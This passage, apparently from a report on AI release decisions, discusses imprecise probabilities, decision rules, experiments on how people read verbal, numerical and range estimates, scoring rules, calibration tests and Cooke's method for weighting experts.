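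Combining several experts' answers is harder still. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledged that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which people have practised more. There is therefore a stronger case for asking experts the two questions than for combining their answers with these rules.

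### Choosing without a single probability

A judge who can weight the possibilities has a mean and can use the expected-loss rule. A judge who has only a set of probabilities needs another rule. Suppose the safety team thinks the chance of a general weakness is somewhere from 5% to 40% and will not be more exact. As well as releasing the model or holding it back, the developer could offer it only to vetted customers, with a fifth of the benefit and a fiftieth of the risk. Each option has the following average value in units:

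| Option | If a weakness is 5% likely | If a weakness is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.41 | −10.06 |
| Release to vetted customers | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Under the most cautious rule, the developer finds each option's lowest average value across the range and chooses the option for which that value is highest. Here it would release the model to vetted customers, because 0.16 is higher than 0 and −10.06. If vetted access were impossible, it would hold the model back.

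A more permissive rule rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. It rules out holding the model back, because vetted access is always better. It allows a full release, but only because a full release is slightly better than vetted access at the bottom of the range, where the weakness is between 5% and about 5.1% likely. The developer may therefore choose either vetted access or a full release.

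Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several such rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, even though at every chance of heads in that range some other bet pays more on average. Another rule rejects a bet only if a single alternative beats it throughout the range, and this leaves four bets, including the one that pays 2.35. A stricter rule keeps only bets that are best at some probability in the range, which drops that bet and leaves three. When there are only two options, these last two rules always keep the same ones.

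Troffaes does not name one correct rule. The permissive rules have the advantage of leaving fewer options as knowledge improves. The worst-case rule usually selects a single option even when the decision maker knows nothing, which is convenient but may hide that ignorance.

The choice of rule matters less if the developer can still test. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the weakness exists, but would reduce the payoff by 0.1 units. Testing first is worth about 1.71 units if the weakness is 5% likely and 1.04 if it is 40% likely. Both values are higher than any in the table, so all of these rules lead to testing. A developer can therefore sometimes act sensibly without settling on a single probability or a rule.

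Aryeh Englander made a similar suggestion about government policy in a comment on a post at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. Englander accepted that forecasts of AI catastrophe are unreliable but argued that this uncertainty shows neither that restrictions are necessary nor that they are unnecessary. He thought governments should choose policies that suit a range of possible risks.

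### Ranges that excuse anything

A company that names its decision rule before anyone sees the estimate has much less freedom to interpret the result as it likes. This partly addresses critics' objection that a range straddling the threshold lets a company do whatever it already wanted to do. The company might promise, for example, to compare the mean with the threshold, and to use the upper end if its judges cannot agree on a mean. Judges could still widen their ranges to avoid being wrong, so the company also needs to grade them in a way that penalises needless width.

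The worst-case rule raises the opposite problem. If full release and holding back are the only options, the rule forbids release unless the safety team can show that the probability of a weakness is no higher than about 6%. One pessimist whom nobody can refute could therefore block release. The rule also depends on the assumption that holding the model back is safe. If delay is dangerous too, both options have a bad worst case, and the rule favours avoiding whichever danger someone describes in more alarming terms.

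An extremely wide range may not respond to evidence at all. The standard method updates each probability in the range separately, and evidence can't change a probability of 0 or 100%. Someone who starts with a range from 0 to 100% will therefore still have that range after almost any test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem and the reply that nobody should start from such a range. A safety team that says "it could be anything" should at least exclude values it does not take seriously.

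New information can also widen a range. Suppose you know nothing about whether a claim is true, so your range for it is 0 to 100%. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, either the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and the claim lands face up. Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly 50%. Now you know the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your range for heads is also 0 to 100%. With exact probabilities, a free test never makes a decision worse on average. That guarantee weakens with ranges, so a developer that uses them should check how each possible result would affect its decision.

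Elga's objection to sets of probabilities concerns series of decisions. Someone offers you two bets on rain, one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not it rains. But if your probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. The permissive rules therefore allow you to refuse both bets and miss a certain gain.

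Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people who use ranges can make reasonable series of choices. Other philosophers found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. A developer can avoid the trap by comparing whole plans, such as a policy for its next five releases, because refusing both bets is plainly worse than taking both.

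Even people who favour sets of probabilities doubt that the decision rules for using them settle hard cases. Bradley defended sets in a doctoral thesis, tried several of these rules on choices about climate change, and reached largely negative conclusions.

Elga also considers acting on the midpoint of a range, the simplest way to turn it into a decision. He objects that this defeats the purpose of giving a range, because someone who thought the evidence too thin for an exact probability would bet as if they had one. The midpoint is also the wrong number for small risks. The midpoint of 0.01% and 3% is about 1.5%, nearly five times the first judge's mean of 0.309%. Officers who receive only the two ends and use the midpoint would act on an estimate the judge never made.

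## Whether people decide better with words, a number or a range

Most experiments on this question have used weather forecasts, lotteries or predictions about world politics. Most participants were students, volunteers or members of the public, and the probabilities were rarely below 1%. A committee deciding whether to release an AI model usually faces lower probabilities and much higher stakes, so some of the results apply to it better than others.

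### How readers interpret words

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities terms such as "very likely" conveyed. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, while the panel defines it as over 90%. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the term, twice as many people interpreted the most extreme terms correctly. Even then, only 40% gave percentages that matched the panel's definitions, the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma reported. Budescu told them that some people may have let their own views about the climate affect their answers.

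If release committees read words in the same way, they would take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than its author intended. A member who already believed the model was safe might take it to mean a smaller one. Printing the range beside the rating would reduce both errors but not remove them. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let authors give a narrower range than the standard one when the evidence allows it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". AI developers need this more than climate scientists do, because nearly all the developers' estimates would fall in the IPCC's lowest band.

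In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested how people act on such words. They gave 200 British adults five lottery tickets, each with a different chance of winning £2. They told 51 people the chance as a percentage and 149 the matching IPCC term, then asked everyone for the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. For a 75% chance, worth 150 pence on average, people who saw the percentage asked for 154 pence and people who saw "likely" asked for 140. The gap grew to about 23 pence when the researchers compared similar people and kept only those who had read "likely" as roughly 75%. Bodenberger and Thommes think that people value a gamble less when they are unsure of its odds, even if they guess them correctly.

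This effect may not carry over to release decisions, where a committee weighs a small chance of a severe loss. Earlier research that Bodenberger and Thommes cite suggests that people avoid unknown odds mainly when they stand to gain something and the odds are moderate or high.

The results for the smallest chance are more relevant. The median reader took "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's term for at most 1%, to mean 5%, and one reader answered 95%. An exact number did not make people treat the chance as small. People told that they had a 1% chance of winning wanted 75 pence on average for a ticket worth 2 pence, almost the same as people who saw the words. People who did well on a numeracy test asked for much less. A committee that reads "0.3%" may therefore know what the judge meant and still misjudge how much it matters. The judge can help by writing the expected loss beside the probability.

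### How much accuracy is lost by rounding

US intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to state probabilities in words or numbers. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this as favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. Many analysts still prefer words. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, argued that an analyst who chooses between a 60% and a 70% chance is relying on gut feeling.

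Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether such fine distinctions contain any information. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts from 1,832 volunteers, who answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world events in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers sorted the percentages into bands and replaced each one with the midpoint of its band. They tried two bands to represent phrases such as "we judge", which tell the reader only that something is more likely than not. They also tried three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven, for the intelligence agencies' standard lists of terms.

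The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives 60% to an event that happens scores 0.16. The table gives the average increase in the score after rounding. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament.

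| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands, 2015 US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were so low, but rounding still reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters. A developer that rates risk as low, medium or high would lose a good deal of what its best judges know, while a seven-term scale would make an average judge only slightly less accurate.

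How much accuracy rounding loses depends on where the estimates lie, and most estimates of catastrophic risk would fall in the lowest of the seven equal bands, from 0 to 14%. Rounding superforecasters' estimates in that band to 7% made their scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the score on the typical question improved slightly. Under logarithmic scoring, which penalises people more heavily for being nearly certain and wrong, rounding improved the accuracy of forecasters as a whole by 7.5% on the typical question, because many of them had given estimates too close to zero. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision had helped especially with very rare events. In the tournament, that was clearly true of the best forecasters but not of the typical one.

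A committee should therefore give more weight to a precise small number from someone with a good forecasting record. Rounding everyone else's estimates to 7% would not solve the problem, since it would block every release under a 0.2% threshold. The tournament also provides little evidence on whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 1%, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, confusing the two barely affects a forecaster's score.

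Friedman and colleagues rounded people's numbers afterwards instead of asking some people for words and others for numbers, so they could not test whether people think differently when they have to write a number down. They measured how accurate the forecasts were, and nobody in the tournament had to act on a forecast.

### Percentages and precautions

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a thesis supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, LeClerc (2014) had 304 students play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to salt the roads on each of 120 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. To minimize expected loss, as in the rule for releases, the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

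All the students saw a temperature forecast. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, a third saw it as a number of days out of 100, and a fourth saw a recommendation to salt or not from a computer that applied the 17% rule. LeClerc calculated how much worse each group's decisions were, on average, than the best possible ones. The difference was $330 a night with the temperature alone, $293 with the recommendation, $223 with the percentage and $205 with the number of days. Students who saw the probability in either form also trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature. These advantages disappeared among students whose early forecasts were less accurate.

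The students who saw the recommendation could have made the best possible decisions by always following it, but they did not do reliably better than those who saw only the temperature. If a safety team sends its committee only a verdict, such as "we recommend release", the committee may override good advice because it cannot see the reasons for it.

Percentages improved decisions overall, but near the threshold they caused students to fail more often to salt when they should have. LeClerc looked at nights with a 10% to 23% chance of freezing. Students who saw percentages salted unnecessarily on 10% of the nights below the threshold, compared with 30% for students who saw only the temperature. But they failed to salt on 65% of the nights above the threshold, compared with 51% for the temperature-only group. Students who reported using a percentage as their cut-off gave about 31% on average,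 nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students who saw a probability in either form, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. A release committee should therefore be given the threshold with the estimate, so that it doesn't have to work the threshold out during the meeting.

LeClerc then tested a rare event with 294 students. On one night, the temperature might fall to 0°F (about −18°C) or below, which would cost $12,000 unless the student had paid $2,000 for a special treatment. The threshold was again 17%. Some students saw the chance as a percentage, while others saw how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, for example 13.5 times greater when the chance was 31%. The table shows the share of students who paid for the treatment.

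| What students saw | 10% chance | 17% chance | 24% chance | 31% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| Temperature and percentage | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Temperature and comparison of odds | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

Most students who saw a percentage failed to protect the roads even at a 31% chance, almost twice the threshold. Those who saw only a temperature forecast, such as 2°F, did better, but perhaps only because they expected severe cold. Most students who saw the comparison of odds treated the roads when they should have, but 41% also paid for treatment at a 10% chance, when it was not worth the cost.

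A committee might likewise be reassured by a risk of 0.3% even though the threshold is 0.2%, and alarmed to hear that a model is three times as risky as the last one when the risk has only risen from 0.001% to 0.003%. A judge can give the probability and the comparison, and say whether the probability is above the threshold. LeClerc did not test that combination.

The students played for small prizes, and the chances were at least thirty times higher than 0.3%. Their age and education may matter less. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reported that the benefits of numerical forecasts do not depend on higher education or special abilities.

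### How readers use ranges

People who see a range may simply act if it crosses the threshold, so how the author draws the range can determine the decision. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people decided whether to cut off electricity to prevent strong winds from starting wildfires. Participants were more cautious when the chart showed a 95% range for the wind speed than when it showed a 50% range.

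The same could happen with a release. Suppose a judge's median estimate is 0.05%, with a 90% range from 0.005% to 0.5%. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the 50% range runs from about 0.02% to 0.13%. With a threshold of 0.2%, a committee using the simple rule would hold the model back if it saw the 90% range and release it if it saw the 50% range. The mean is about 0.13% in both cases, so the expected-loss rule favours release. A developer can prevent this by setting the confidence level of its ranges in advance and always reporting the mean too.

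Fygenson and colleagues also tested adding a statement of the forecasters' confidence to a chart with a 50% range. In three experiments, more than 900 US adults decided whether to cut the power and were paid more for better decisions. Under the payment rules, the best choice was to leave the power on when the chance of dangerous wind was 25% or less and to cut it when the chance was 50% or more. In the first experiment, a "low confidence" label made people more likely to cut the power at 25% and less likely to cut it at 50% and 75%. "High confidence" made little difference at most levels of risk. In the later experiments, "medium confidence" and "high confidence" did not differ consistently in their effects.

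Low confidence made people less decisive on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a safety team estimates a risk of 0.25%, just above a 0.2% threshold, and adds that it has low confidence in the figure. The committee may become more willing to release the model, even if the 0.25% is a mean that already accounts for the team's doubts. The team could avoid this by saying what it is unsure about and whether a test could settle it.

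There is less evidence from professionals. According to Fygenson and colleagues, experienced grid operators in an earlier study responded to different ways of showing uncertainty much as members of the public did, but tolerated far less risk. Experience may therefore change how cautious people are more than how they respond to the form of an estimate. If so, a developer can use experiments with the public to choose between forms, but not to predict how often its committee will approve a release.

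Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied how 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, used software that forecast how many nurses each shift would need. When the researchers added 95% ranges to the forecasts, the staff's confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. They spotted days that needed action about as accurately, scoring 0.96 without ranges and 0.94 with them, where 1 is perfect. But they scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the most certain forecast of care demand, although the software offered an explanation that a wider range meant more uncertainty.

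The study is a weak test of whether ranges improve decisions, because the software highlighted the days that needed action, so staff could find them without the ranges. It gives stronger evidence that professionals can misread a range even when an explanation is available. A committee should therefore discuss in its own words what a range means before relying on it.

People's motives and worldviews can also affect which values in a range they think most likely, as *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies. Being good with numbers did not remove the effect, but explaining the correct interpretation reduced it. If the judge says only that a risk lies between 0.01% and 3%, a product manager may assume it is almost certainly near the bottom, while a worried safety researcher may assume it has a good chance of being near the top. Both have less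 room to guess if the judge adds that there is a 90% chance of the lower value and a 10% chance of the higher one.

### Trust and blame

People may prefer one way of stating a probability for reasons other than how well it helps them decide. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) found that people judging forecasts in hindsight tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, if the forecasters had given a range instead of a single number. In one of the paper's studies, participants thought a range was more useful for decisions when the probability was higher, and a single number more useful when it was lower.

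That second result gives some support for using single numbers in release decisions, where probabilities are low, although it concerns what people found useful, not how well they decided. The result on blame gives a judge a reason to choose a range even when a single number would help the committee more. Words may protect a judge too, because vague words help speakers keep their credibility after a wrong forecast. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research showing that this is part of the reason people prefer to state uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. A developer that lets judges choose the form should therefore not treat their preference as evidence that the form works.

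Rude (2023) predicted that people would find a narrow estimate more credible when the answer is knowable and a wide range more credible when the outcome is random. If that is right, committees may distrust ranges when ranges are most useful, such as when a test could show whether a model's safeguards have a general weakness.

### Testing AI release decisions

No published experiment appears to have compared words, numbers and ranges in actual AI release decisions. Research on AI risk has mostly asked people what they believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard gave a median estimate in the 40–60% band for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question. The audience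 chose from bands, while the researchers could write any number. The comparison doesn't show how much this difference affected the answers, because the audience had also chosen to attend and the surveys were more than two years apart.

An experiment on release decisions would need participants who make or advise on them, such as developers' safety leads and product heads, outside evaluators and regulators. Each would read 25 short descriptions of fictional models and, for each model, choose to release it, release it only to vetted customers, hold it back or pay for another test. The researchers would assign each model a risk between 0.01% and 3%, with many close to the threshold, and tell participants the benefit of release and the loss from a catastrophe.

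The researchers would then present the risk in one of five forms, chosen at random for each model: an undefined word, a word with a published band, a mean, a 90% range, or a mean with a range and the reason for its width. Every participant would see five models in each form, so differences between cautious and bold people would largely cancel out. Because the researchers would know the risk, they could grade each choice by its expected loss, as LeClerc did, without waiting for a rare disaster.

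If one form led to the best choice 70% of the time and another 80%, the researchers would need roughly 290 decisions in each form to detect the difference reliably. Sixty participants would give 300, though the researchers would need somewhat more participants if each person's answers were very similar. For half the models, they could tell participants that a competitor was about to launch, to see which form was easiest to interpret wishfully. Some participants should also decide in groups, because release committees do.

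The experiment would show how the form alone affects readers, because the researchers would express the same risk in each form. It could not reproduce the pressure of a real launch, and it would not show whether judges make better estimates when they have to write a number. A developer could study both by randomly varying the form of its internal assessments for routine changes, such as updates to a classifier. Judges would estimate the chance that outsiders find a working jailbreak within 30 days, managers would decide whether to ship the update, and the company would know the result when the 30 days ended.

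## How overconfidence is measured

A developer can check whether its staff were overconfident by comparing their recorded forecasts with what happened. The method depends on which kind of overconfidence the developer wants to measure and whether staff gave probabilities or ranges.

### Three errors with one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes three different errors that psychologists had called overconfidence. People overestimate themselves when they think they did better than they did, like a student who believes five of ten quiz answers were right when only three were. They overplace themselves when they wrongly think they did better than other people. They are overprecise when they are too certain of an answer, such as by giving ranges that are too narrow. In experiments the paper reviewed, ranges that people were 90% sure contained the right answer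 did so less than half the time.

AI developers can make one of these errors without the others. A company overestimates its classifiers if it thinks they block 99% of dangerous requests when they block 95%. It overplaces them if it wrongly thinks they work better than a competitor's. An evaluator who is certain that the same classifiers block 60% to 65% of those requests is overprecise but underestimates them.

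Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question quizzes each and asked them how likely each possible score was, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. People overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, where they thought they had scored 1.50 on average but had scored 0.71. They underestimated their scores on the easy ones, where they thought they had scored 8.64 but had scored 8.86. But they tended to think they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better on the easy ones.

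A developer that grades its staff only on easy questions may conclude that they underestimate themselves, although the same people would overestimate themselves on hard ones. Staff also do not necessarily underestimate rare dangers. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as their own chance of injury in a terrorist attack.

### Calibration tables

A calibration table groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) describes two hypothetical experts who each forecast rain for 1,000 days, giving each of ten probabilities to 100 days. The table shows six of the ten groups.

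| Stated chance of rain | Rainy days out of 100, expert A | Rainy days out of 100, expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | 25 | 1 |
| 45% | 45 | 1 |
| 55% | 55 | 99 |
| 75% | 75 | 99 |
| 95% | 95 | 99 |

Expert A is perfectly calibrated. Expert B is badly calibrated and underconfident, because it almost never rained when B gave a 45% chance. An overconfident expert's table would show the reverse, such as 20 rainy days among the days given a 5% chance.

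Yet B's forecasts are more useful. Someone who took an umbrella only when the forecast was above 50% would get wet on 5 days out of 1,000 with B's forecasts and on 125 with A's. So calibration is only part of what makes a forecaster good. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Calibration tables also need many forecasts. If a calibrated judge gives a 5% chance to each of ten independent events, there is about a 9% chance that two or more happen. The table would show these 5% events happening at least 20% of the time, and the judge would look overconfident by chance.

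### Scores for a single probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It combines calibration and the ability to distinguish events that happen from those that don't. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, expert A averages about 0.17 and expert B about 0.09, so B scores better even though B's table shows worse calibration. A developer that wants to know whether its staff are overconfident needs both the table and the score.

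The Brier score also encourages judges to report the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they believe. If a judge believes the probability is q and reports p, the judge's expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest only when p equals q.

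Simpler scoring rules can encourage staff to misreport their beliefs. If a developer penalized staff by the absolute difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the harm occurred, 0 if not), someone who believed the risk was 0.3% would expect a penalty of about 0.6% for saying so and 0.3% for reporting zero, so staff would learn to report no risk.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred, so lower is again better. The table compares two forecasters of an event whose true rate is 1%.

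| | Forecaster says 1% | Forecaster says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Average Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Logarithmic score if the event happens | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Logarithmic score if it does not | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% makes the average Brier score less than 1% worse and the average logarithmic score 25% worse. The worst possible Brier score for one forecast is 1, so when the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores only slightly worse than a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic score is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so a developer that uses it should not let anyone answer zero.

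Even the logarithmic score ranks the overconfident forecaster first until an event happens. Each time nothing happens, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores about 0.009 higher than one who says 1%. When an event happens, the first forecaster scores 2.3 lower, which cancels the gain from about 254 uneventful forecasts. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 61% chance that a record of fifty forecasts contains no event, and the overconfident forecaster then looks better.

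Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is. A developer should therefore choose its rule before it sees the results. The logarithmic score suits small probabilities better.

### Scores and hit rates for ranges

The interval score charges a forecaster for the width of a range and for any miss. For a range from L to H that should miss the truth a share α of the time, the score is:

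(H − L) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth falls outside the range

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each point by which the result falls outside the range adds 20 to the penalty. Suppose one evaluator predicts that a new model will score between 60 and 70 on a test, and a colleague predicts between 40 and 80. If the model scores 68, the first evaluator's penalty is 10 and the colleague's is 40. If it scores 72, the first evaluator's penalty is 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, and the colleague's is still 40. Neither very wide nor very narrow ranges always get the lower penalty.

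Nane and Cooke show that the developer must set the confidence level. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a forecaster who honestly reports a 90% range, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95, while one who honestly reports a 2% range, from 0.49 to 0.51, has an expected score of 0.51. Because lower scores are better, a forecaster free to choose the level would report the 2% range, although the true value would almost always fall outside it.

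The score also depends on the units, so a developer cannot directly add a score in dollars to one in percentage points. For small rates, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, scoring the logarithms of the values makes sense. A forecaster who says 0.01% to 0.02% when the rate is 0.2% has missed by only 0.18 percentage points on the ordinary scale, but by a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale.

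A developer can test an evaluator's ranges by counting how many contain the true value. Suppose an evaluator gives ten 90% ranges and only five contain the true value. If the evaluator were calibrated and the questions independent, the number of hits would follow the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly five hits would be 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.149%, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 0.16%. A calibrated evaluator would do this badly about once in 600 sets, so this evaluator is very probably overconfident.

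A ten-question test reveals only large calibration errors. A calibrated judge giving 90% ranges would capture seven or fewer of the ten answers about 7% of the time, so a score of seven is weak evidence of overconfidence. With twenty questions, the chance of capturing fourteen or fewer falls to about 1.1%. Capturing all ten answers doesn't show skill, because anyone can do that with wide enough ranges.

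The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If all ten questions concern one new model and the judge is wrong about how capable it is, that single mistake may cause most of the ranges to miss. A developer should therefore spread the questions over several models and subjects.

### Why the rare event cannot provide the grade

All of these measures require data on outcomes, and there is almost none for catastrophes. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per release, but the true risk is 1 in 100. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would barely help reveal the error. If the releases are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in 50 releases is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, at the true risk and 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, at the estimated one.

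| Releases without a catastrophe | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

About 300 releases without harm would be strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100. A company that releases six models a year would take fifty years to reach that number. To show directly that the risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 releases without harm.

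The developer's estimate in this example is wrong, and a catastrophe would be evidence of the mistake. There is an even chance of one within 69 releases. But a single catastrophe would not prove that the rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. A catastrophe is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so someone who had thought the lower rate ten times as plausible would now think the two equally plausible.

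Real releases also share safeguards and grow more capable, so 300 of them would be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe another problem with grading an estimate such as the chance that attackers of a given skill will break into a defended network. The estimate is a rate under stated assumptions, and one success or failure could occur under a wide range of rates. They therefore look for tests that any reliable estimator must pass. Its estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers and should move in the right direction when it receives relevant evidence. An estimator that fails either test is unfit for use, but one that passes may still be wrong about the original question.

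### Cooke's method

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to grade experts on questions whose answers can be checked. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method. Experts answer the questions of interest, whose answers nobody can check, along with calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the calibration answers, but the analysts do or will learn them later.

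For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, the truth should fall in the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The analyst measures how far an expert's actual shares s differ from these expected shares p with the formula I = Σ s × ln(s/p), summed over the four bands. The analyst then multiplies I by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy.

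Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true answers fall in the four bands zero, four, five and one times. The expert's accuracy score is about 0.68. If a second expert's counts are two, three, two and three, five of the ten true answers fell outside the 90% ranges, and the score is about 0.014. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the approximation behind these scores is poor for so few questions, though analysts can still use it to find large differences.

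The analyst weights each expert by multiplying their accuracy by their informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. If the two experts in the example gave equally narrow ranges and both passed the cut-off, the more accurate one would get about 49 times as much weight.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts did so badly on the accuracy test that a calibrated expert would do as badly less than 5% of the time.

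Weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them, so Cooke and colleagues used cross-validation. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Averaged over the splits, the weighted combination of experts scored higher than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the probability of a result that strong would be about 1 in 5 million. Colson and Cooke had earlier found that the weighted combination scored higher in 26 of 33 studies.

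The weighted combinations did better than the equally weighted ones because their ranges were narrower, not because they were more accurate. On the test questions, the weighted combinations had an average accuracy score of 0.43 and the equally weighted ones 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated judge would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that weighting roughly doubled informativeness, which is about the same as halving the length of a 90% range. A developer may not want this tradeoff when most of the expected loss lies near the top of the range, and should look at the accuracy score by itself as well as the combined score.

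The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Seven experts each got no weight with some sets and all the weight with others. Cross-validation therefore supports the method in general but does not show that any one study's weights are right. In the San Diego study, equal weights did better than weights based on calibration questions, however many questions Colson and Cooke used.

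To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average accuracy would be higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better than others, at least on questions like those they answered.

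An expert's grade on calibration questions is evidence about their estimates of catastrophic risk only if the questions require the same knowledge and reasoning. AI developers could ask experts what share of red-team attempts got past a classifier last month, or how many people in a laboratory trial finished each step with a model's help. A good grade on these questions would support an expert's estimates for those steps of an attack, but not their guess about how many groups want to attempt one.

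Weighting also cannot correct an error that every expert makes, such as when everyone on an AI panel overlooks the same route to disaster. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that experts tended to be wrong about the same things. Which question was asked explained about 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while which expert answered explained less than 2%.

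### Grading near-term questions

Developers can also grade ordinary forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known. Before each release, staff could predict the model's scores on tests it has not yet taken, the chance that outsiders will publish a working jailbreak within a month, or the number of serious flaws that users will report in the first 90 days.

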